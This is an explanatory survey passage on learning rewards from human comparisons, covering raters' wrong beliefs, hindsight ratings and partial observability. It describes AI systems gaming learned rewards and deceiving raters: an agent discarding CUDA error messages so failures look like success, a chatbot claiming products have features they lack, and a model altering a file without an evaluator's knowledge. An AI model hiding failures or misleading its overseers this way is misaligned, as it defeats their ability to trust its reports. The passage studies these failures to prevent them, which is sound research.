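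Marklund and Van Roy made the test deliberately hard by removing all pairs that ended on the same square. The program learned faster when every segment ended on the same square. When they multiplied the raters' forecasts by 2, 4 or 8, the program learned much more slowly, and a shared ending helped even more. Showing raters segments with a shared ending is therefore an easy precaution against mistaken forecasts on a small grid, but two clips of a walking robot or two conversations seldom end in exactly the same state.

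The method also depends on raters judging by bootstrapped return. If they judge by partial return, the program learns that $V$ is 0 everywhere. But if they judge by cumulative advantage and are wrong about the dynamics, none of the three models recovers the raters' goals. These raters judge the decision instead of the outcome. Even after seeing a robot move left from square 1 and hit the wall, they might give it the highest rating because they still think moving left was right. The mistake then affects every step of the segment, so a program can't confine it to a forecast at the end.

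Raters may also change their minds as they watch. Someone who sees the robot hit the wall may stop believing that the grid wraps round, and their labels from before and after would then reflect different forecasts. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling this as an extension. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) adds that a person may keep track of different facts about the situation than the agent does, and that a program would have to learn those as well.

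### Do people's beliefs change their labels?

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) argues that wrong beliefs about dynamics spoil demonstrations, because demonstrators have to plan a route, but do not affect comparisons of two trajectories that have already happened. This is correct when raters judge by partial return, or when nothing of interest can happen after the last frame.

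In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised trial with 211 people to test whether beliefs about dynamics affect feedback. They asked participants to help an elf plan a route across a grid to a cookie without falling into holes. They told some participants that the ground was stable and cliff edges were safe, and told others that the ground was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. The goal was the same for everyone. Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path along the edge, then gave feedback in three games. In one they chose between two routes, in another they dragged a route into a better shape, and in the third they placed obstacles to interrupt the elf's plan.

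The instructions changed what people believed about the ground, and these beliefs affected their feedback. The pattern held in all three games, both when the pictures showed grass and when they showed ice. Shaheen and colleagues also measured each person's beliefs and route choices before giving the instructions, which makes it less likely that existing differences between people explain the result. Most participants were undergraduates at one American university.

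But the trial doesn't settle the disagreement about completed trajectories. The team never showed Elfie walking a route, so that participants couldn't learn about the ground by watching. Participants therefore compared plans and had to predict whether she would slip. A person comparing two finished walks would see whether she slipped and need to predict only what came next. The trial also didn't test whether a program using bootstrapped return could recover the participants' goals. That still needs a test with people, because Marklund and Van Roy's simulated raters followed the formula exactly.

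### The captured queen

A rater's forecasts can cause trouble even when they are correct. As Van Roy points out, a chess player cares about the queen only because it helps to win. A rater will still tend to prefer a segment in which the agent captures the opponent's queen. A program that fits this preference with partial return has no $V$ to adjust, so it must assign a reward to capturing queens, even though the rater valued the capture only as a means of winning.

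*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how this confusion arises and how much damage it can do. Suppose raters judge by bootstrapped return and compare single moves from the same state. The two moves differ only in where they lead, so the labels depend only on $V$. With unlimited labels, a program that assumes they judge by partial return learns a reward function equal to $V$ plus a constant. If the segments are longer, it learns a mixture of the true reward and $V$.

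Their main example has three states: a common state, a stepping stone and a goal. The common state gives a reward of 0, and a robot that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. When it succeeds, it reaches the stepping stone, which gives a reward of −1. From there, the robot can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

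With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a robot that keeps moving earns an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose the program has learned the right rewards for the common state and the goal, but gives the stepping stone 5 instead of −1. Under the learned rewards, staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step, while going round the circuit earns only 1.03 because the robot spends nearly all its time trying to leave the common state. The robot therefore stays on the stepping stone, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible.

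Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing between reward and value, however slight, leads to this worst outcome if M is large enough and ε small enough. If the program learns $V$ itself from comparisons of single moves, the goal doesn't need to be very valuable. When ε is 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is enough.

An accurate advantage function avoids this problem, because the robot receives a reward of -1 for wasting a move at B on the charger map. If its reward were instead the value of its square, it would collect 10 each time it stayed there. So the harm depends on how fully raters allow for where a segment started. If they allow for it fully, the program learns something like an advantage, and if they ignore it, the program learns something like a value. The subjects in the delivery study allowed for it only partly, which would put the learned scores in between.

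The problem is likely when an agent can't return often to states with high reward and can stay as long as it likes in states that are promising but unrewarding. Marklund and colleagues find both conditions in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used a learned reward function to train an agent on the game, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game, but the agent could stay near the key and collect the learned reward indefinitely.

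Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for progressively longer periods. If the learned reward gives credit for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the system may get the most reward by repeating one-minute exercises forever. A provider would probably notice and fix this, but the system might then get stuck on another intermediate step. The therapist is a thought experiment, and the formal result covers only the three-state example. They accept that real learned rewards are unlikely to be the exact mixture of reward and value that their definition requires.

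Estimating $V$ separately should help, because the program can then include the ladder's value in $V$, but the estimate would have to be very accurate. In the three-state example, the error that ruined the robot's behaviour was 6 points on a range of 101, or about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simulated grid, it took about 15,000 labels to reduce the typical error to 0.1.

### Inferring what someone wrongly believes

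A program can also try to estimate the person's beliefs directly. Most research on this uses people's actions instead of their comparisons. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who takes a roundabout route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. A program that assumes the person knows which shops are open would infer that they wanted vegetarian food and perhaps liked the walk. The paper's program also allows for the possibility that the person wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. It assigns probabilities to combinations of preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation, according to how well each explains the route.

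When 40 people wrote their own explanations of this route, the three most likely types of explanation were the same as the program's. False beliefs and plain preferences both ranked above a plan to avoid temptation. The match makes the program a reasonable model of how people explain each other's behaviour, but the walker was fictional, so nobody could check the explanations against what the walker wanted.

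A single route can't show which explanation is right. To narrow it down, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, first watch people do tasks with known goals. If someone is clearly trying to land a spacecraft between two flags but keeps crashing, the program can look for a version of the physics in which their actions would have made sense, then use it to infer what the same person wants in new tasks.

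Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers with three engines. They flew as though they underestimated gravity, and a program inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. The program then converted each command into one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect, and players landed successfully more often and crashed less. In a separate simulation, a standard method failed to learn a user's goal when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct, but succeeded when it used the inferred beliefs. A method that estimated goals and beliefs at the same time did better than random guessing but much worse than the standard method with the inferred beliefs.

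In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) extend the idea to people who give feedback on a robot's behaviour. According to Shaheen and colleagues, they showed that ignoring a person's mistaken beliefs can lead a program to infer the opposite of what that person wants. Not every mistake is so harmful. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated demonstrators who underestimated how often a move goes astray. The error in the learned reward depended less on how wrong their belief was than on how much it changed their actions.

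All these methods have to assume something about how a person's goals and beliefs produce their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't supply that assumption. The paper splits a person into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns goals into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who walks to the cafe may want to be there and plan well, or may want to be anywhere else and always choose the action that serves that goal worst. More observations don't help, since the proof already assumes the program knows what the person would do in every state.

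Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives the same behaviour and adds little to the description, so an explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd explanations, such as that the person has no goals and just acts this way, are simpler still. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs normative assumptions, their term for judgements about what counts as a goal and what as a mistake.

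The Alignment Theorem doesn't contradict this result, because its second axiom is such an assumption. It rules out raters who consistently choose the future they like less. The program would learn the opposite of such a rater's goals, and nothing in the labels would reveal the mistake. The axiom is still milder than an assumption about how people plan. Comparisons can work with this weaker assumption because, as Marklund and Van Roy point out, a segment includes outcomes as well as actions, so a rater can judge whether things went well without knowing how to make them go well.

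### Showing raters what happened next

Developers can make forecasts unnecessary, rather than correct for bad ones, by letting raters see the consequences before they give a label. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, apply this to chatbots that give advice. A rater's forecast there depends partly on what the chatbot has told them, so training on immediate reactions rewards the chatbot for making people too optimistic.

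In the main test, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the features of the three options, so the customer has to ask. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the highest possible score is 1.

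A large language model played the customers and supplied the labels. For each type of advice, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons between conversations with two shops. In ordinary training, the simulated customer chose the better service right after the conversations. In what they call hindsight simulation, the customer bought a product and learned whether it had the feature before choosing.

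A small chatbot trained on immediate reactions earned an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average score was −0.71 because it had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training it on hindsight ratings, given after simulated outcomes were shown, lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the score to 0.18. The score was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own underlying model simulated the outcomes, though less accurately than a large model. Liang and colleagues explain that the chatbot can't improve its rating by distorting the simulation's predictions, because the simulation has no access to its advice.

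They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, using a different small model and direct preference optimisation.

| | Trained on immediate reactions | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |

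People were about equally happy with both chatbots before they knew the outcome, so a program trained on their labels from that point would have learned almost no preference for the honest one.

These people tested the finished chatbots and did not supply the training labels. In a separate check on ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each, the majority chose the same shop as the simulated customer in all ten. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios are few, and the choices between shops were simple.

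As with the longer segments in SP3O, hindsight leaves the rater less to forecast. Suppose each step counts for γ times as much as the one before. Liang and colleagues show that after N steps of hindsight, the future that the rater still hasn't seen can change the comparison by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

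The calculation assumes that the rater sees what would really happen. If a simulator supplies the consequences, its model of the environment replaces the rater's beliefs, and a simulator that wrongly treated the treasure grid as wrapping around would mislead everyone who relied on it. Checking a television against a list of features is about the simplest kind of simulation. Liang and colleagues expect advice with long chains of consequences to need more elaborate simulations.

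Their hindsight method also failed in a way that better simulation of the purchase wouldn't fix. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two options had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 machine had them. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so the outcome gave them no reason to complain.

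## What happens when a rater cannot see everything the agent did?

Showing raters the consequences of an agent's actions helps only if they can see the consequences that matter. The customer who paid $950 for a dishwasher, for example, never saw that the $770 one had the same racks. AI agents increasingly work unobserved. Lang and colleagues give the examples of a chatbot that reads web pages its user never sees and a software assistant that works in the background. They show mathematically what happens when such agents are trained on a rater's judgments as if the rater had seen everything.

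### A gap in the log

In one example, an agent setting up software on a user's computer has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. The drivers always install, but CUDA sometimes fails. The rater sees only a log of messages. The agent can add a short instruction to the CUDA command to discard error messages, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log.

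The returns below include a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure, as in the paper's main experiments.

| What the agent did | What the log shows | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the drivers and stopped | Drivers installed | 1 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −5 |
| CUDA succeeded | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |

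Stopping after the drivers and hiding a failure produce the same log, so the rater has to guess which happened. The rater's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure. If it is 0.5, the rater values the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

In the general model, the rater sees an observation $o$ instead of the sequence of states $s$ that produced it, and forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what happened. The rater then compares expected returns under that belief:

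$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o_1)}[G(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o_2)}[G(s)]\Big)$$

Here $G(s)$ is the return of the sequence. Raters compare whole episodes, so they don't have to forecast anything. The belief can be any set of probabilities, sensible or not.

The training program has the full record of each episode and assumes that the rater had it too. It therefore gives each episode the value that the rater gave to its log:

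$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}[G(s')]$$

where $O(s)$ is what the rater sees when $s$ happens. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels, the program learns exactly this function, apart from an added constant. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. Training then looks for the policy, meaning the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, with the highest average $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$. They write this average as $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and the true average return as $J$. So training maximises how good the agent's behaviour looks to the rater, which may differ from how good it is. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

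### How much suspicion is enough?

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. The table gives each plan's true average return and how good the plan looks to each of two raters.

| Plan | True average | Looks like, suspicion 0.5 | Looks like, suspicion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

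The best plan is to try CUDA and log any errors. The agent learns this plan with the more suspicious rater, but with the less suspicious one it learns to hide errors, because a hidden failure looks like −2 to that rater and a logged one looks like −4. The agent switches from hiding errors to logging them at a suspicion of 5/6, or about 0.83. If the penalty for hiding a failure is $r$, the threshold is $5/(5+r)$, so a rater who penalizes hiding more can suspect it less often and still teach the agent the best plan.

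A rater therefore has to assume that at least five in six of these logs conceal a failure. That assumption becomes false once the agent has learned to log its errors, but it does no harm because the agent no longer produces such logs.

Suspicion doesn't always help, though. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the drivers.

| Plan | True average | Looks like, suspicion 0.5 | Looks like, suspicion 0.9 |
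|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

Stopping never looks best to the rater, however suspicious the rater is. A hidden attempt that fails leaves the same log as stopping, and one that succeeds leaves a much better log, so hidden attempts look better on average. The agent makes hidden attempts when the rater's suspicion is below 5/6. When suspicion is higher, it tries to install CUDA openly, even though it will probably fail, because the rater would suspect something worse if the log didn't mention CUDA.

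### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To describe these failures in general, Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistakes in each direction:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)\big)$$

The overestimation error $E^+$ is how much better an episode looks than it is, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is how much worse it looks. A bar over either symbol means its average under a policy.

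Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ and looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if it has a lower $\bar{E}^-$, meaning that the rater underestimates it less, but also a lower true return. Neither definition depends on the agent's intent.

Hiding errors when CUDA works half the time is deceptive inflation. With a suspicion of 0.5, it raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5. Making open attempts when CUDA rarely works is overjustification. With a suspicion of 0.9, it reduces the average underestimation from 5.4 to 0, but it also lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

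Their theorem is that if training chooses a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look best to the rater, the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best one. The proof is short. In any episode, the two errors differ by exactly the gap between appearance and truth, so on average

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

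for every policy $\pi$. The chosen policy looks better than the best one and is actually worse, so the right-hand side is larger for the chosen policy. The left-hand side must be larger too, which is possible only if overestimation has gone up or underestimation has gone down. If overestimation has gone up, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because it also looks better. If underestimation has gone down, it meets the definition of overjustification, because it is also worse.

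The theorem allows for misjudgements that don't lead to bad behaviour. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the chosen policy is the best available but looks better than it is, and others in which it is better than it looks but not the best available. The outcome depends on how the rater's errors differ between policies. These errors can concern things outside the agent's control. In another example, some episodes start in a bad state, and the agent learns to skip a rewarding step because taking it would reveal the bad start.

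### Too little trust

In their second installation example, a missing log message has the opposite meaning. The agent installs Python, a programming language, and then may try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The log normally records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no message. The agent can ask for a verbose log that confirms success, but the rater finds the extra text annoying. A silent success adds 5 to the return, a success with a verbose log adds 4, and a failure subtracts 1.

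If NumPy doesn't appear in the log, the agent either installed it silently or never tried to. The table again assumes that half the attempts succeed, and counts only what each plan adds to installing Python. "Trust" is the probability the rater assigns to a silent success.

| Plan | True average | Looks like, trust 0.1 | Looks like, trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
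| Try NumPy, log only errors | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Try NumPy, verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A distrustful rater trains the agent to fill the log with text the rater doesn't want, which is called overjustification. A trusting rater trains it to do nothing and take credit for a silent installation. The agent's behavior switches from the first to the second when the rater's trust reaches 0.3. The best plan is to try to install NumPy and log only errors, but training doesn't select it at any level of trust, because a real attempt might produce an error, while stopping always leaves a clean log.

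These raters all follow the logistic formula, but judging differently wouldn't necessarily help. Lang and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, two of which look identical to the rater. The best action usually leads to the better of these two, but occasionally to the third, which is worse and looks different. The rater can't distinguish between the two identical-looking outcomes, so the program gives them the same value. If that value is high, the agent avoids the best action because another action produces the same appearance without risking the third outcome. If it is low, the agent aims for the third outcome. No way of labelling would teach the agent to choose the best action.

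Lang and colleagues demonstrate these failures with proofs and with training runs that use a simulated rater, whose suspicion or trust they set directly. The learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted in the CUDA runs, and in all but four settings in the NumPy runs. This confirms the calculations but doesn't show how suspicious real people are when they see a gap in a log.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite related results in trained systems. In one, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether the agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then believed the model had completed a checklist. Tests with people are rarer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language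 Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that people approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF, but those people were limited by time, not by a partly hidden record.

### If the program knows what the rater believes

The problem arises partly because the program assumes the rater saw everything. It could instead use what the rater believed happened to calculate each label's probability. If the rater is known to have mistaken a hidden failure for a decision to stop, the program can treat the label as a judgement about stopping.

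Lang and colleagues show how much can be learned from such a rater's comparisons, even with unlimited labels and exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs. They represent the beliefs as a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, where each row corresponds to a possible observation and gives the probability that the rater assigns to each sequence of states. Multiplying $\mathbf{B}$ by the return function $G$ gives the return that the rater expects given each observation. The labels reveal only the differences between these expected returns.

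Suppose that someone changes the return function by raising the value of some sequences and lowering the value of others, so that the changes average out to zero under the rater's belief for every observation. The rater would give exactly the same labels as before. Mathematicians call the set of all such changes the kernel of $\mathbf{B}$, written $\ker \mathbf{B}$. The program can rule out some of them, because a return must be a sum of rewards for individual states. The returns that can arise in this way form the set $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$, where $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ is the operation that adds up the rewards along a sequence. The changes that remain are what Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity:

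$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

The labels determine the return function, apart from an added constant, exactly when this set contains only zero. Otherwise, the true return function plus any member of the set fits the labels just as well.

In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent added the instruction to discard errors. Suppose the rater thinks that half of all successes included it. Both kinds of success are truly worth 10 on top of the drivers, but the labels reveal only their average, so they fit equally well with 14 for a success with the instruction and 6 for one without. If CUDA works half the time, those values would make hiding errors worth 5 on average and logging them worth 1.5. The agent would then hide its errors, even though the program had correctly allowed for the rater's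 suspicion.

In the NumPy example, the program can resolve the ambiguity even though the rater still can't tell a silent success from giving up. Failed NumPy installations appear in the log, so the program can compare episodes in which NumPy fails with and without Python. This comparison gives the value of installing Python, and therefore of stopping after it. If the rater's trust is 0.5 and the ambiguous log seems worth 2.5 more than Python alone, the silent installation must be worth 2.5 / 0.5 = 5.

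In another example, two hidden states look the same but tend to last for different lengths of time. A rater who knows this forms different beliefs after a short gap than after a long one, and that difference is enough for the program to work out a separate reward for each state.

### Testing the correction

Lang and colleagues compared ordinary learning with learning that accounts for the rater's beliefs in four settings.

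| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief | Ordinary learning | Belief-aware learning | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | Suspicion 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | Suspicion 0.9 | Log errors | Stop after drivers | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy | 50% | Trust 0.9 | Stop after Python | Log only errors | Log only errors |
| NumPy | 50% | Trust 0.1 | Verbose log | Log only errors | Log only errors |

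Ordinary learning found the best plan in none of the four settings, while belief-aware learning found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three to luck, because the ambiguity about CUDA's two kinds of success was also present when the chance of success was 10%. The theory therefore guaranteed success only in the two NumPy settings. The simulation also made the problem unusually easy. The program was given the exact beliefs and the exact probability of each choice for all 28 pairs of episodes, so it didn't have to estimate anything from a limited number of labels.

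Accounting for the rater's beliefs can also make things worse. In an example with three options, two look the same to the rater and are equally good, and the third is better. Ordinary learning picks the third. A belief-aware program might instead learn a return function that fits every label but gives one of the worse options an enormous value and the other a terrible one. So the program also needs a safe way to choose among the return functions that fit the labels.

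An unreliable view may be less of a problem than one that leaves something out. Suppose two options are worth −1 and 2, and a rater mistakes one for the other a third of the time. If the rater knows this and starts out thinking both are equally likely, they should expect a value of 0 when they seem to see the first option and 1 when they seem to see the second. The difference in the labels is smaller than the true difference of 3, but a program that knows the error rate can calculate the true difference from it. Lang and colleagues prove that this works even if the program doesn't know which option the rater seemed to see each time.

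In practice, nobody will know a rater's beliefs exactly. If there is no ambiguity, the paper's robustness theorem limits the damage from a small error:

$$\|\tilde{G} - G\| \le \rho \cdot \|G\| \cdot Q$$

Here $\tilde{G}$ is the return function that the program infers, $\rho$ is an upper limit on the size of the program's error about the belief matrix, and the double bars denote overall size. The factor $Q$ depends on the true beliefs and on which returns are possible. If $\rho$ is small enough, halving it halves the worst possible error in the result.

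But $Q$ can be very large when the rater can barely tell things apart. In the two-option example, a simpler version of the bound limits the error in any policy's estimated average return to $18 \rho \|G\|$. If the rater identified the option correctly 55% of the time instead of two-thirds of the time, the limit would be $200 \rho \|G\|$, and it would hold only for much smaller errors about the rater's beliefs. The program therefore needs a very accurate model of what a near-blind rater believes. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) finds a similar dependence on accurate beliefs in the reverse case, where the program can't observe the full state.

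### When knowledge replaces sight

Lang and colleagues also consider a rater who knows the agent's exact policy and how the environment works, and who updates their beliefs perfectly. For this rater, $J_{\mathrm{obs}} = J$ for every policy, however little they can see.

In the CUDA example, suppose the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides any failure. A rater who knows this can tell that a log mentioning only the drivers means the installation failed, so their suspicion is 1. If half the attempts succeed, the rater values the plan at the average of 11 and −5, which is 3, its true value. If the agent always stops after the drivers instead, a rater who knows this has a suspicion of 0 and correctly values the same log at 1. A rater who saw no log could still calculate both averages from the policy and CUDA's success rate.

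A rater with a poor view of the agent's work can therefore compensate by knowing more about its habits and its environment. The equality concerns averages, so such a rater might still misjudge individual episodes. The rater must also update these beliefs each time training changes the policy, because beliefs that were right about the old policy may be wrong about the new one. A rater who could calculate a policy's average return without watching it would also have little need to compare its episodes. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and no other part of their paper depends on this result.

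### Beliefs about features

People don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of states, though the model requires them to. A code reviewer is more likely to think that the code works and is fairly simple. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, the general properties that the rater cares about. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

In their model, the rater attaches a reward $R_i$ to each feature $i$. If feature $i$ is actually present in an episode $\xi$ to the degree $\lambda_i(\xi)$, and the rater looking at an observation $o$ believes that it is present to the degree $\epsilon_i(o)$, then

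$$\text{true return} = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\, R_i, \qquad \text{rater's score} = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\, R_i$$

The same rewards appear in both formulas, so the program can estimate them from the rater's scores and what the rater believed, then apply them to what actually happened. For most of the paper, Lang and Forré assume that raters give scores directly, which is simpler to analyse than comparisons.

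One of their examples is a coding agent judged on four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The rater reviews four pieces of code and misses the vulnerability in one of them. Because the rater believes none of the code has a vulnerability, the scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities can still fit them.

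Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the rater notices solves the problem. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the rater gives 2 to valid code whose vulnerability they missed and −3 to valid code whose vulnerability they noticed. The program can infer that a vulnerability lowers the score by 5 and correct the first score from 2 to −3. To do this, it has to find the missed vulnerability itself and determine that the rater missed it.

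Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The program can recover the true return if the features of every possible episode are a weighted combination of the features the rater believes are in the observations. It can therefore succeed even when raters misread many observations, as long as they sometimes notice each kind of thing that can go wrong.

Assumptions about what the rater could care about can also help. In another example, the rater sees a hand and a button from one side and can't tell how far away either is. The program can recover the return if it assumes that the rater values mirror-image scenes equally, but not if it allows that the rater might value them differently.

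### What covering would require

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, let alone of that person's beliefs about them. Lang and Forré therefore propose using a substitute belief model, so that the program doesn't have to find out what the rater's own features are. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and rater's scores that the other allows. If the substitute covers the rater's real model and leaves no ambiguity, then any rewards that fit the scores in the substitute also give the correct true return.

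A sufficient condition is that a single linear translation turns the substitute's features into the rater's, both for what happened and for what the rater believes happened. A substitute with a huge number of features is more likely to meet this condition, but it may leave more ambiguity because more reward functions will fit the same scores.

Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from two large AI models like those behind chatbots. One reads the full record of an episode. The other reads only what the rater saw, and its internal activity should represent what the rater would believe. The program learns weights that predict the rater's scores from the second model's activity, then applies the same weights to the first model's activity to judge what happened.

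This depends on whether simple weights can pick out the rater's concepts from the models' internal activity. Lang and Forré cite earlier work that found that many human concepts in AI models can be picked out this way. But to judge agents that outperform people, the model reading the full record would also have to recognise features that the rater can't, such as whether a difficult proof is correct.

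The second model would have to share the rater's blind spots, which Lang and Forré consider the most speculative part of the plan. They suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. Prompting might change only what the model writes, because some studies have found that a model's internal activity can distinguish true statements from false ones even when its output is false. An earlier version would know less, but it wouldn't necessarily miss the same things as a person.

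The plan is simplest when the rater's view doesn't contain the missing information, so even a more capable rater couldn't find it. Developers could then use the same model for both jobs, fitting the reward function only to what the rater saw and then applying it to full records. This is ordinary RLHF except that training no longer links labels to events the rater couldn't have known about. It is still an open question whether a reward function trained only on partial records would judge full ones correctly.

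Using comparisons instead of scores would weaken the guarantee. Comparisons leave an unknown constant in the rater's scores. In the theory, this constant does no harm if the features of every episode and observation add up to the same total. The internal activity of large AI models usually has no such fixed total, so the constant could change which episodes rank highest. Lang and Forré leave the question of how much this matters to future experiments.

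## What if the evidence is visible but the rater lacks the time or attention to use it?

Even a rater who can see everything may not have time to read it. Suppose a chatbot drafts contracts, and raters have five minutes to compare each pair of long drafts. In one pair, the drafts are about equally good. In another, a clause on page 30 of one draft makes the client liable for every loss. If raters seldom reach page 30, the labels for both pairs will split close to 50–50, and the standard formula will estimate a small difference in both cases.

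Xing says the first pair is hard to compare because the two options are close, while the second is hard because the difference between them is hidden. A near-even split might also mean that raters have no real preference, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues is common on complex and value-laden questions. The hidden difference is the dangerous case, because the client would care a great deal about that clause.

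### Attention as a multiplier

In Xing's model, the chance that a rater picks the first item is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \mathrm{logistic}(\eta + \beta\,\Delta)$$

Here Δ is the true difference in reward, the one the rater would find after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β is attention, which is never negative. The default η covers whatever sways the rater regardless of merit, such as the order of the items or a liking for tidy formatting. Some versions of the standard formula also have a β that is the same for every comparison, but Xing lets it vary.

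The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of more information against the effort of getting it. The more effort the evidence takes, the lower β is. Xing uses the theory to motivate the formula but doesn't claim to derive it in full.

With no default, the better item wins 52.5% of the time when the true difference is 0.1 and attention is 1, and also when the true difference is 5 and attention is 0.02. With full attention, the better item in the second case would win more than 99% of the time.

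If raters pay equally little attention to every comparison, the ranking is distorted little, because all the fitted rewards shrink in proportion. The distortion is greater when some differences are easier to see than others.

### Every majority right, the ranking wrong

Xing shows this with three items, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. B and C might be two versions of the same contract, one of them clearly missing a signature page, while A has an unfamiliar structure that takes effort to follow. The table uses one of Xing's settings. Its last column comes from fitting a single score to each item, with the same number of labels for each pair.

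| Pair | True difference | Attention | Raters who pick the better item | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

Most raters choose correctly in every pair, yet the fitted scores rank B (1.11) above A (0.98) and C (0). This happens because B beat C by a wide margin, while A's narrow win over C lowers A's score.

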